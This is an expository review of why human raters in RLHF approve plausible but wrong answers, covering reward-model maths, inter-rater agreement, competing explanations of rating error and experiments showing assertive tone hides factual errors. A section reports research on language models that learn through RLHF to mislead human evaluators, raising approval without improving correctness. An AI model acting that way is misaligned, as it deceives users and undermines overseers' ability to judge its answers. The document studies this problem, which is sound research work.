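# Rater error in human feedback for language models: why raters accept plausible answers too early, and what reduces it

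## How human ratings train language models, and how a rater can stop checking too early

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model is a program that continues a text. After its first training, on a very large body of writing, it can continue a question in many ways, only some of which are useful replies. Nobody has found a formula for usefulness, so companies pay people, called raters, to compare answers, and then train the model to give the kind of answer that raters choose.

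The method depends on the raters' care. A rater can approve an answer because it seems plausible, before checking it or comparing it with the alternative. This premature acceptance doesn't show in the data, because a hasty choice and a careful one produce the same label.

In mathematics and programming, a machine can often check an answer by comparing it with a known solution or running the code. Most other tasks have no such test. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a collection of some 40,000 rated comparisons from NVIDIA, gives the example of writing an engaging story. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to rate answers. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that it is unknown how much of the data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from other models.

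### From one choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Before the comparisons, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts (whatever users type in), and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.

Suppose the prompt is "When did the Suez Canal open?" The model picks each word partly at random, so it can give two different answers to the same prompt. In this invented example, answer A is: "The Suez Canal opened in 1859. Built by Ferdinand de Lesseps's company, it shortened the sea route from Europe to India by thousands of kilometres." Answer B is: "I think it was 1869, but I'm not certain. The digging began about ten years earlier." The canal opened in 1869. Answer A gives the year digging began, but everything else in it is true.

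A rater reads two answers and picks the better one. The two answers and the label together form a preference pair. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had raters talk with the model and choose between two replies at every turn. Raters could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal, so "somewhat better" and "far better" became the same label in the training data.

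The next step is to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. It learns from the preference pairs through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, whose role in RLHF Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on the subject, explains:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answer A has a score of 1.2 and answer B has a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69. The reward model therefore predicts that about 69 raters in 100 would choose A. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction.

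Training compares this prediction with the rater's choice and applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. If the rater chose A, the penalty would be −log(0.69), or 0.37, and training would move the two scores slightly further apart. If the rater looked up the date and chose B, the penalty would be 1.17, and training would push the scores towards each other more than twice as hard. The strength of the push equals the probability given to the answer the rater didn't choose, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. The calculation doesn't use the canal's actual opening date. The reward model gets only the texts and the label, and has to learn from many thousands of pairs what the chosen answers have in common.

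Reward models predict raters' choices imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of the others.

In the last step the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A second term holds it back from drifting too far:

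objective = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that it gave before this step began, and β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from π₀. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as before loses 0.23 points of reward, so the change increases the total reward as long as the score rises by more than that. OpenAI ran this step on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels, using the reward model's scores in place of raters' judgments throughout.

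Bai and colleagues give an example of a reward model scoring a pair of answers like the Suez one. Anthropic's researchers wrote both answers by hand, in response to a question about how US presidential elections work. One was an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search Google, and the other was a fluent account with errors, including a total of 270 electors. (There are 538; 270 is a majority.) The researchers considered the admission of ignorance better, but the reward model gave the fluent answer a much higher score. This is weaker evidence about raters than it may seem, because the reward model was trained only on model-written text, and Bai and colleagues suspect that human-written answers were too unlike that text. In general, how much rating errors damage a reward model depends on whether they cancel out across many pairs.

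### One comparison, from the prompt to the choice

Rating the Suez pair takes a few minutes at most. The rater reads the prompt and sees that the answer must be a year. Unless she already knows the year, she has nothing yet to check the answers against.

She reads answer A, which gives the date in its first sentence without hedging. The rest fits what she vaguely remembers about de Lesseps, and within seconds she has the impression that the answer is good. She can stop checking at this point, before reading any of answer B. If the task requires only a click, she can choose A right away.

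If she goes on to answer B, she finds a different date and an expression of doubt. This contradiction is the most useful information on the screen, because she can infer from it that at least one answer is false, even though she does not know which. She can miss it if she is reading for tone and completeness. She can also notice it but immediately decide that A must be right because A sounds confident and B does not, in which case she again stops checking too early, although she has read everything.

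Searching for the canal's opening date would show her in under a minute whether answer A has it right. But she may search for de Lesseps instead, find that he did build the canal, and take this as support for all of answer A. Or she may find a page about the start of construction, see "1859", and close the tab. In both cases she has checked something and would say so if asked.

When she chooses, the rater might pick A even if she has found the right date, because A tells the user more about the canal and she gives one wrong digit little weight. More checking would not change that judgement about what matters in an answer. The choice is also relative. Lambert points out that both answers in a pair can be wrong, in which case the chosen one is only less wrong than the other.

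Employers have given raters quite different instructions. In 2022, Anthropic told its raters that "lying isn't helpful", but Bai and colleagues did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred replies with web addresses that led nowhere, which a single click would have revealed. For NVIDIA's collection in 2025, Wang and colleagues encouraged raters to search the internet, forbade them to consult a language model, and required a written reason of 10 to 50 words for each choice. Requiring a reason makes it harder to choose without reading the replies, but raters can still skip checking facts such as dates, because "A is clear and complete" is an acceptable reason.

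Training treats every "A" the same, whichever of these routes led the rater to it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF measures real preferences, point out that this assumes the rater has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling raters who disagree recovers the truth. They accept that this is reasonable when one answer is clearly better, but in the Suez pair the better answer is clear only to someone who has checked.

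### Four psychological accounts of stopping early

Long before anyone rated the output of a language model, psychologists had described several ways that people stop checking too early. Four of them recur in discussions of rater error, and they are easy to confuse because each can lead a rater to choose answer A.

Satisficing means taking the first option that seems good enough instead of searching for the best. The economist Herbert Simon proposed the idea in 1956. He argued that living things adapt well enough to get by but do not generally optimise, and that a simple stopping rule can serve a creature with limited knowledge and ability to calculate. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea to surveys. He proposed that when finding the best answer would take real mental work, some respondents settle for a satisfactory one. They may search their memory only partly or not at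 all, and one symptom is that they pick the first alternative on the list that looks reasonable. *Satisficing*, a methodological report for the long-running General Social Survey of American opinion, found that the habit can badly distort the conclusions researchers draw from correlations between answers.

In anchoring, the first value or answer a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65, although they all knew that the wheel had nothing to do with Africa. Paying subjects for accurate estimates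 did not reduce the effect.

The term "premature closure" comes from medicine, where it means no longer considering alternatives once one diagnosis seems to fit. In *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (2005), Mark Graber, Nancy Franklin and Ruthanna Gordon reviewed 100 cases of diagnostic error. Faults in the doctors' thinking contributed to 74 of them, and premature closure was the most common fault.

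The comparison between doctors and raters is an analogy. Both can stop looking for other explanations once the first one fits, but the medical figure is not an estimate for rating work. A doctor has to think of the alternative diagnosis herself, whereas a rater has the alternative answer on the screen. A doctor may also learn weeks later that she was wrong, but raters seldom get such feedback.

The halo effect means judging separate qualities by an overall impression. Edward Thorndike named it in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), after studying how army officers rated their men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings correlated far more than such different qualities plausibly could. He concluded that the officers had formed a general opinion of each man and let it influence every separate rating.

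Applied to the Suez pair, these accounts lead to different expectations about what the rater does and about what would make her choose B.

| Account | What the rater does | What should change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Finds A good enough and skims B or skips it | Better pay, fewer comparisons per hour, an easier check |
| Anchoring | Reads both, but judges B from the starting point that A has set | Putting B first; better pay should do little |
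| Premature closure | Settles on 1859 and takes B's 1869 for a mistake | A reason to reopen the question, such as a request to argue for B |
| Halo effect | Credits A with accuracy because it reads well | Rewriting B in A's confident style; order should matter little |

The four accounts differ most in how much effort the rater makes. A satisficing rater has saved herself work and could do better if she had more reason to. A rater who has anchored on A, or who judges it too favourably because it is well written, may be trying hard. Order distinguishes the accounts less clearly than the table suggests, because a satisficer also favours whichever acceptable answer comes first. A satisficer may well know that she has not checked, while a rater who has already settled the question believes there is nothing left to check. Because a single wrong label fits all four accounts, an experimenter has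 to vary pay, order or style and see whether the errors change.

### Agreement between raters, and why it is not accuracy

Most projects cannot measure how often their raters are right, because that requires a gold label, which is a reference judgement from an expert, an automatic test or a much longer examination. They instead report agreement, which is how often raters give the same label. If ten raters all wrongly choose answer A in the Suez pair, agreement is 100% even though accuracy is zero.

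Estimating raters' accuracy from how often they agree requires assumptions about their mistakes. Suppose each of two raters picks the better answer with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 72.6% then corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%. It also corresponds to an accuracy of about 16%, because two raters who are usually wrong can agree as often as two who are usually right. If the same fluent sentence misleads both raters, their mistakes are not independent and the formula no longer applies. For example, two raters who are wrong on the same 30 pairs out of 100 agree on every pair, although each is only 70% accurate.

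Low agreement between raters is just as hard to interpret, because two people can disagree about which of two poems is better without either having made a mistake.

Ouyang and colleagues reported that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, whom OpenAI had hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Most of the training comparisons had a label from only one person, so there was no second label to compare. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and its raters agreed on about 63% of some 320 comparisons, and called this poor. Choosing at random between two options would give 50% agreement. They had picked their raters for the quality of their writing, on the theory that people who write well also judge well, and had not screened them on their labels.

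Since chance can produce so much agreement, many researchers report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If raters choose each side half the time, 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.26 and 72.6% gives 0.45. Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree. *PairPref* (2026), a test of how models use remembered preferences, had two people check 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but chance agreement at those acceptance rates is also 99.5%, so kappa was 0 and their agreement gave no evidence that either could spot a bad pair.

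Raw agreement in newer data looks similar to that of 2022, with no sign that four years of practice have increased it. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 people from a graduate computer science course relabeled 720 of Anthropic's pairs, with "no preference" as a third option. Two raters gave the same label 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, 16 raters first passed an entrance test on easy pairs. Their agreement still averaged only 67.0% over 11 types of task, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3%. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged 400 pairs of replies from a dementia-care dialogue system and reached a Fleiss's kappa (the version for more than two raters) of 0.52. In *Memory-Aware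 Reward Modeling* (2026), when raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they preferred the same answer as before in 68.0% of them. The tasks and options differ too much to rank these results.

Language models acting as judges agree with one another more often than they agree with people. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports rates of about 80% and 70% for three models. All three also tended to choose the second answer, one of them more than 60% of the time, even though the order was random. This shared bias raises agreement between the models regardless of the quality of the answers.

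The highest agreement figures come from filtered data. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA collection, up to five people rated each answer. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team kept only the three closest ratings and added further human review. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined the individual ratings from that collection and found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 24% of pairs, even without counting pairs where nobody felt strongly. Wang and colleagues again kept the three closest ratings, removed pairs where even those were far apart, and got a kappa of 0.890. These kappa values are weighted to count large differences more heavily than small ones, so they are not directly comparable with the other figures.

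This kind of filtering removes careless and eccentric ratings, as intended, but it could also remove a careful one. If four of five raters choose answer A in the Suez pair because it sounds right, and the fifth looks up the date and chooses B, the three closest ratings are all for A, so the filter discards the rating from the only person who checked.

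## Four explanations of why raters approve wrong answers

Satisficing, anchoring, premature closure and the halo effect each describe how one rater makes one judgment. A company that trains a model has tens of thousands of labels and knows that some are wrong. How it should handle the wrong labels depends on what they have in common. Some researchers think these errors are random. Others attribute them to a bias that most raters share, and still others doubt that the raters had any preference to record. Survey researchers tend to blame the way companies ask the question.

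### Random error

The simplest explanation is that raters make random mistakes. A rater can usually tell which answer is better, but she occasionally misreads a line or clicks the wrong button, whatever the answers say. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) assume that every pair has a true preference, and that the recorded label is that preference flipped with a fixed probability below one half. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, is a relative of RLHF that trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The researchers change DPO's penalty so that the effects of the flips cancel on average. They prove, under simplifying assumptions about the model, that the result approaches the best achievable model as the number of pairs grows, although a higher flip rate means more pairs are needed.

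Treating rater errors as random noise is attractive because nobody has to find out why a particular rater went wrong. Raters only need to be right more often than not and to make their mistakes independently. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. A reward model that learns from thousands of similar pairs does much the same averaging, even when each pair has a single label. Anthropic's researchers had a related hope in 2022, when they decided not to screen raters on their labels. In a passage quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), they expected varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" to give about as good a return on the money spent as a smaller collection with heavier checking.

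The explanation also doesn't require all raters to be equally careless. Ghafouri and colleagues, who reject it, say that its strongest version gives each rater her own reliability and each item its own difficulty, so that a statistical model can account for any pattern in the mistakes. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) extends the tolerance for error beyond wrong labels to poor texts that a model imitates before it sees any preference pairs. In a test on film reviews, such texts lowered the reward that DPO achieved, unless training moved the model far from its starting point.

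The method needs the flip rate to stay below one half. If the confident tone of answer A in the Suez pair misleads 60 raters in 100, the majority is wrong, and collecting more labels only makes a wrong majority more certain. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested their method on labels they had flipped at random themselves, which guaranteed that the condition held, so their tests don't show whether real raters meet it.

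### Shared error

A reader can see in seconds whether an answer is fluent, but checking whether it is true may require a search. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, argue that raters try to make their task easier and so rely on surface qualities more than on accuracy. All raters face this difference in effort, so they will probably take the same shortcut on the same answers. In the researchers' data, raters agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer had refused a request (0.94 on a scale that corrects for chance) but much less on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). The researchers attribute the gap partly to the effort of checking facts.

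Tone makes the shortcut worse, because people tend to believe statements made as plain fact and to take complex language as a sign of knowledge. Linguists have long studied such judgements of speakers, and Hosking and colleagues expected raters to judge written answers the same way. They varied how assertive the answers sounded and found that raters missed more errors in the assertive ones. Asking raters separately about accuracy only partly prevents this, because the halo effect can distort that judgement too.

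So far this is an argument about labels. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, carry it forward to the trained model by distinguishing three measures of an answer:

- R*, the quality that developers want, such as correctness. Establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit, which costs too much to do at scale.
- R_human, the verdict of an individual rater who works against the clock.
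- R_train, the score from an automatic stand-in for such raters, usually a reward model.

RLHF raises R_train by whatever means work. If well-argued cases for wrong answers tend to persuade raters, a reward model that imitates those raters will probably score such cases highly, and the language model will learn to write them. Human raters will then approve the model's wrong answers more often than they did before RLHF, because they have the same weakness that the reward model learned from them. R_train and R_human both rise, while R* does not change. Wen and colleagues call this "U-sophistry", with the U for "unintended", because nobody set out to build a misleading model.

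A flaw that the reward model shares with its human raters is dangerous because human inspection misses it. By contrast, when researchers trained a summarising program on a crude automatic score that counted overlapping words, the summaries were barely readable, and anyone who looked at them could reject them. More labels from the same kind of rater don't fix a shared flaw, since they make R_train a closer copy of R_human, including its mistakes.

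This argument could fail at one step, because the language model gets scores only from the reward model, R_train, during training. To mislead people, it has to learn tricks that fool them as well as the reward model, which Wen and colleagues accept is harder than fooling the reward model alone. They tested whether this happens under ordinary training and concluded that it does. They recommend more research on helping people evaluate answers. Hosking and colleagues think precise instructions, plenty of examples and knowledgeable raters would reduce the problem but not remove it.

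### No settled preference

Both explanations so far depend on each pair having a right label, which the rater either records or misses. Ghafouri and colleagues first ask whether the rater had a preference at all. They base their case on about sixty years of behavioural research. In 1964 Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave nearly unrelated answers. They seemed to have had no opinion and to have given one because somebody asked. Other people form an opinion on the spot. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed in 1971 that people can choose one option over another and then rate the rejected one higher.

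People can also be unaware of what influenced their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The subjects chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned its position, and they explained their choice by citing differences between the stockings that did not exist. If raters do the same, the companies that require written reasons may learn little from them about how raters chose, even when the reasons are sincere.

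Ghafouri and colleagues divide responses into four types and recommend handling each differently. A non-attitude reflects no underlying opinion, so a developer should drop it or give it less weight. A constructed preference depends on whatever stood out to the rater at the time, so the developer should ask a better question and interpret the answer cautiously. Some responses come from a faulty task, such as one that confused the rater, and the developer should fix the task or screen the raters. Only a genuine preference is ready to use for training. The authors therefore argue against handling all four types with a richer noise model, because it would put responses that contain no information about values on the same scale as responses that are informative only while the wording stays the same.

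They concede to the statistical approach that if a rater picks A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to record a weak preference for A and train on it. They worry about variation that depends on the wording or the order of presentation, because a model should not learn it. They also point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting, and a third practical. Each could give the same answer every time, so repeating the question would not reveal that their labels measure different things.

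Wu argues that independent errors cancel out when a developer pools enough labels, but the framing of a task can bias many raters in the same direction. Methods that correct for noise assume that someone can identify the pattern of the mistakes. Wu doubts this, having found that raters seldom noticed when an experimenter swapped their choice for the answer they had rejected. Wu recommends measuring raters' confidence, checking whether their choices are consistent across several comparisons, and having them commit to criteria before they choose. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating some items, rewording others and reversing the order of the answers. They suggest doing this for a small subset because repeating everything would cost too much, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering labels this way produces a better reward model.

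This explanation suits contested questions better than factual ones, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. The Suez Canal opened in 1869 regardless of what the rater thinks. But she may never have considered how much one wrong year should count against an otherwise fuller answer. Her choice could then depend on whether the previous comparison made her think about accuracy or completeness.

### A faulty procedure

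Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) point out in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* that a rating screen looks much like a web survey, and that researchers have studied the mistakes people make when answering surveys for decades. Answering a survey question can take four steps: understanding it, recalling what one knows, combining that into a judgement, and matching the judgement to one of the options. A rater of the Suez pair could fail at any of them. She may not know whether "better" means truer or more useful. She may remember de Lesseps but not the date, or read both dates without putting them together. Or she may conclude that each answer has a serious fault but have no option to report that.

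The right fix depends on why raters make mistakes, and small changes to a task can affect their answers. Eckman and her co-authors cite an experiment in which people labelled tweets as hate speech or offensive language. People who answered the two questions on separate screens flagged more tweets in both categories than those who saw them on one screen, and models trained on the separate-screen labels performed better. In other data, people flagged fewer tweets as the session went on. Survey respondents also tend to skip instructions and seldom click links to definitions, yet InstructGPT's rating screen put extra information for three of its questions behind links or pop-up text.

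Dsouza and Kovatchev also found evidence that the rating format affects the label. Their students judged the same material once by scoring each answer alone from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the two answers. A student's separate scores implied the same verdict as their direct choice in only 60% of pairs, counting "no preference" as a verdict. The pairs that sharply divided two students in one format mostly did not do so in the other, with an overlap of about a quarter. Because the students used each format only once, some of this may be ordinary inconsistency rather than an effect of the format. Agreement between students was about equal in the two formats, so it gives no sign that changing the format improved the labels.

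The repairs that Eckman and her co-authors propose are mostly standard practice in surveys:

- Before launch, try the instructions on a few people and ask how they understood them.
- Show items in random order, so that no single sequence affects everybody.
- Record how long raters spend on each screen, and remind those who rush to slow down. In web surveys such reminders worked and did not make people quit.
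- Mix in items with known answers, to catch raters who have misunderstood or stopped trying.
- Let raters say that they don't know. One might fear that this gives them an easy way out, but in an experiment with labellers fewer than 3% used the option.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) apply the same thinking to people who check an AI system's suggestions. They start from older research on clerks who verified one another's coding of survey answers. People doing this kind of checking save effort, rely on first impressions, trust sources they like, and assume the suggestion has some logic behind it. The researchers had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. When correcting a figure took extra work, people made fewer corrections and missed more errors, as an explanation based on procedure would predict.

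Two other results fit this explanation less well. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, and attitude to AI was the best predictor of a person's performance, with sceptics catching more errors than enthusiasts. A company could therefore improve its screens and still get quite different labels depending on whom it hired.

### Disagreement that is not error

Many of these remedies discard or outvote unusual labels, which assumes that the unusual label is wrong. When raters have different values, taking the majority label removes the minority's view from the training data. Although Eckman and her co-authors are interested in accuracy, they cite research for the view that variation between people is information and can improve a model.

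The objection is partly right, but it does not explain all disagreement. The students whom Dsouza and Kovatchev recruited mostly disagreed about different pairs in the two formats. If settled values had divided them, they should have disagreed about the same pairs in both. Ghafouri and colleagues add that the remedy depends on the cause. A developer might let the model adapt to different users when raters hold different values, but should rewrite the question when raters have read it differently.

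Coyne argues that the dispute depends on what developers want raters for, which they rarely state. He distinguishes three roles, and what counts as a mistake differs in each.

Whether a label is wrong depends on the rater's role. She may extend the designers' judgement to cases they have no time to decide themselves. The right label is then the one they would have given, and they can overrule her whenever they disagree. She may instead provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. The designers then have reason to take her label seriously even if it surprises them, and it is wrong if it points away from the fact or misrepresents the community. Finally, she may have authority as a member of a group that represents the public and decides on its behalf. The designers then cannot dismiss her label as an error as long as it rests on a reasonable reading of the question.

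Published projects have given raters different roles. OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT that they were "aligning to our preferences", and favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, so their raters extended the designers' judgement. Anthropic let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne interprets as asking them for evidence. Raters rarely have authority in ordinary rating work, since Coyne thinks that requires a random or representative group and the designers' consent. Eckman and her co-authors report that InstructGPT's raters were 22% Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi, and nobody had chosen them to represent the model's users.

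The role also determines which quality checks make sense. Comparing raters' labels with the designers' gold labels suits raters who extend the designers' judgement. Agreement between raters is a sensible measure for them and for raters who report on facts. It is the wrong measure when the aim is to learn how opinion in a population divides, because low agreement may then be an accurate finding. When instructions leave the role open, Coyne calls the result "fragmentation". For example, OpenAI asked raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without telling them whether to apply company policy, their own standards or those of the community. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain low agreement between raters, but he has not tested this and calls for experiments on how instructions affect ratings.

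Coyne advises splitting the task and choosing the rater's role separately for each part. He wants evidence on factual accuracy from people with relevant knowledge, but would let the designers decide style, since the company has a legitimate interest in how its product addresses users. In the Suez pair, the date is a matter of accuracy and B's hesitant tone is a matter of style, but a single click records both. If a rater knows the right date and still chooses A, whether she has made a mistake depends on how much weight the designers give to accuracy and whether she was there to apply their priorities or her own. Coyne does not say how a developer should combine the separate judgements when they conflict, and notes that someone has to set those weights under any scheme.

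### Where the explanations part

| Explanation | Prediction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Mistakes fall on all kinds of answer and matter less as labels accumulate | More labels, or training that tolerates flipped ones |
| Shared error | Many raters approve the same wrong answers, and training produces more of them | Help with checking, so that raters depend less on style |
| No settled preference | Labels change with wording, order or occasion | Test consistency before training, and treat unstable labels separately |
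| Faulty procedure | Error rates change with instructions, layout and workload | Pretest the task, redesign it and monitor raters |

All four explanations could be partly true of the same set of labels, and a developer with a limited budget mainly needs to know which one accounts for most of the damage. One test is whether a confident tone changes raters' verdicts when the facts stay the same. If it does, random error cannot be the whole explanation. Another is whether raters skip checking the answer or are unable to check it. Better pay, more time or a simpler screen should help raters who skip the check, but would do little for those who could not find the mistake even with an afternoon to look.

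The stability of a rater's choices is harder to interpret. A rater who reverses her choice after a week may have had no preference, or may have slipped once. Only reversals that track changes in the wording or order of the answers are clear evidence against random error. Whether mistakes cancel out in a large collection of ratings depends on whether they lean in one direction, and a reward model could in principle learn even a slight bias if it appeared in enough pairs. The explanations differ most over what happens when a developer optimises a model against the ratings. Random errors make training less efficient, but the answers that people approve should still become more accurate. If raters share a weakness, approval can keep rising after accuracy has stopped improving.

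## How confidence, first impressions and order sway a rating

Hosking and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on whether a confident tone sways raters. In two experiments, they separately measured which errors raters notice and which qualities they reward.

### Which errors lower a score

The first experiment used 900 texts: news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were the reference versions that came with the prompts. One group of raters marked whether each text contained each of ten types of error. These included repetition, refusing a reasonable request, factual errors, and inconsistency, which means changing information from the request, as when a summary misreports its article. A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Including quality checks, the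 experiment produced 4,440 annotations.

The researchers then estimated how many points each type of error cost a text:

predicted score = b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Here b is the score of a text without errors, e is 1 if raters reported that type of error and 0 if they did not, and w is the number of points the error takes off the score. The method, Lasso regression, keeps the weights small and sets a weight to zero when an error type adds too little to the prediction. Six of the ten types had a nonzero weight. Refusal had by far the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered the score much less. The four types with zero weight were the rarest, so the result doesn't mean that raters would tolerate a harmful answer.

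The low weight of factual errors may mean that the raters who gave overall scores didn't notice the errors, or noticed them and didn't mind. The method may also have lowered the weight. Raters agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, and unreliable marks usually shrink a regression weight, however much people care about what is being marked.

### A bad impression spreads to the facts

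Hosking and colleagues had also planted mismatched answers, called distractors, to catch inattentive raters. Each distractor came from the same model as the answer beside it but responded to a different prompt. For example, if answer A, on the Suez Canal, appeared under a request for a bread recipe, a rater should mark it down for relevance but not further for accuracy, because the error in its date is unchanged.

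Raters scored the distractor below its partner more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They correctly reported no more repetition, refusals or formatting faults in distractors than in ordinary answers. But they reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though neither depends on the prompt and the instructions had told them to judge facts "regardless of what the request said".

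The researchers suspect that raters formed a first impression of the whole answer and let it guide their judgement of each error, which is Thorndike's halo effect. Some raters may instead have ignored the instruction and counted any answer to the wrong question as false. Either way, a bad impression led raters to report errors that were not there. For premature acceptance, a good impression would have to make raters miss real errors.

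### A confident tone hides errors

The second experiment tested for this. The researchers generated four sets of texts with an instruction added before each prompt, which raters could not see, and a fifth set without one. The four instructions told the model to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain, to use complex, technical language, or to use words a child would understand. Separate groups of raters marked errors, gave overall scores, and judged how assertive and complex each text was, producing 7,200 annotations of 1,500 texts. The last group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the style as intended.

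The researchers annotated 300 examples of each error type themselves to estimate how many errors the texts really contained. The figures below are the shares of texts with a factual error. They exclude refusals because the instruction to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

| Hidden instruction | Reported by raters | Reported by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
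| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found about twice as many factual errors in assertive texts as in cautious ones, but raters reported them about three times as often in the cautious texts. Even if every error they reported was real, raters caught only about one in eleven in the assertive texts and a little over half in the cautious ones. Inconsistency followed the same pattern. Raters reported it in 2.6% of assertive texts, where the researchers found 19.3%, and in 8.5% of cautious texts, where the researchers found 14.6%.

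Contrary to the researchers' prediction, complex language made no significant difference to the number of factual errors that raters reported. The researchers themselves found somewhat fewer errors in the complex texts than in the simple ones. Complex language did seem to hide repetition, which raters reported in 3.2% of complex texts and the researchers found in 15.2%.

The reference figures are uncertain. The researchers who supplied them also proposed the hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. If they divided the 300 examples evenly among the five versions, each percentage is based on at most 60 texts. The assertive figure would then represent about 14 wrong texts and the cautious figure six or seven, so chance could account for some of the difference.

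The hidden instructions changed what the texts claimed as well as how they sounded. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. A stricter test would take one text with a known error and change only its tone. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and the effect could differ in size with newer ones.

The instructions asked raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but raters had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for errors, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, a rater had to read the prompt and both answers, and check each answer for seven types of error.

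Overall scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation) and with complexity (0.53). Hosking and colleagues leave open whether raters reward confidence or perceive it in answers that are good for other reasons. Texts written under the cautious instruction got the lowest scores, which suggests that tone has some influence. But more of those texts were refusals, and refusal was the error that lowered scores most in the first experiment.

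In an appendix, the researchers report that overall scores followed the marked errors more closely when raters had first worked through the list of errors than when they had never seen it. They interpret this as priming, meaning that the list made raters think about errors when they judged the text's quality. But the raters who saw the list had marked the errors themselves, while the other raters' scores were compared with someone else's marks. One person's two judgements would probably match better than two people's even without priming.

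Kabir and colleagues (2023), in *Who Answers It Better?*, studied ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. According to Hosking and colleagues' summary, people preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed the appeal of ChatGPT's answers to their wordy, chatty style. People still chose the human answer more often than not, and the two percentages can't be used to work out how often the answer they preferred was wrong.

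### Length, bold type and varied vocabulary

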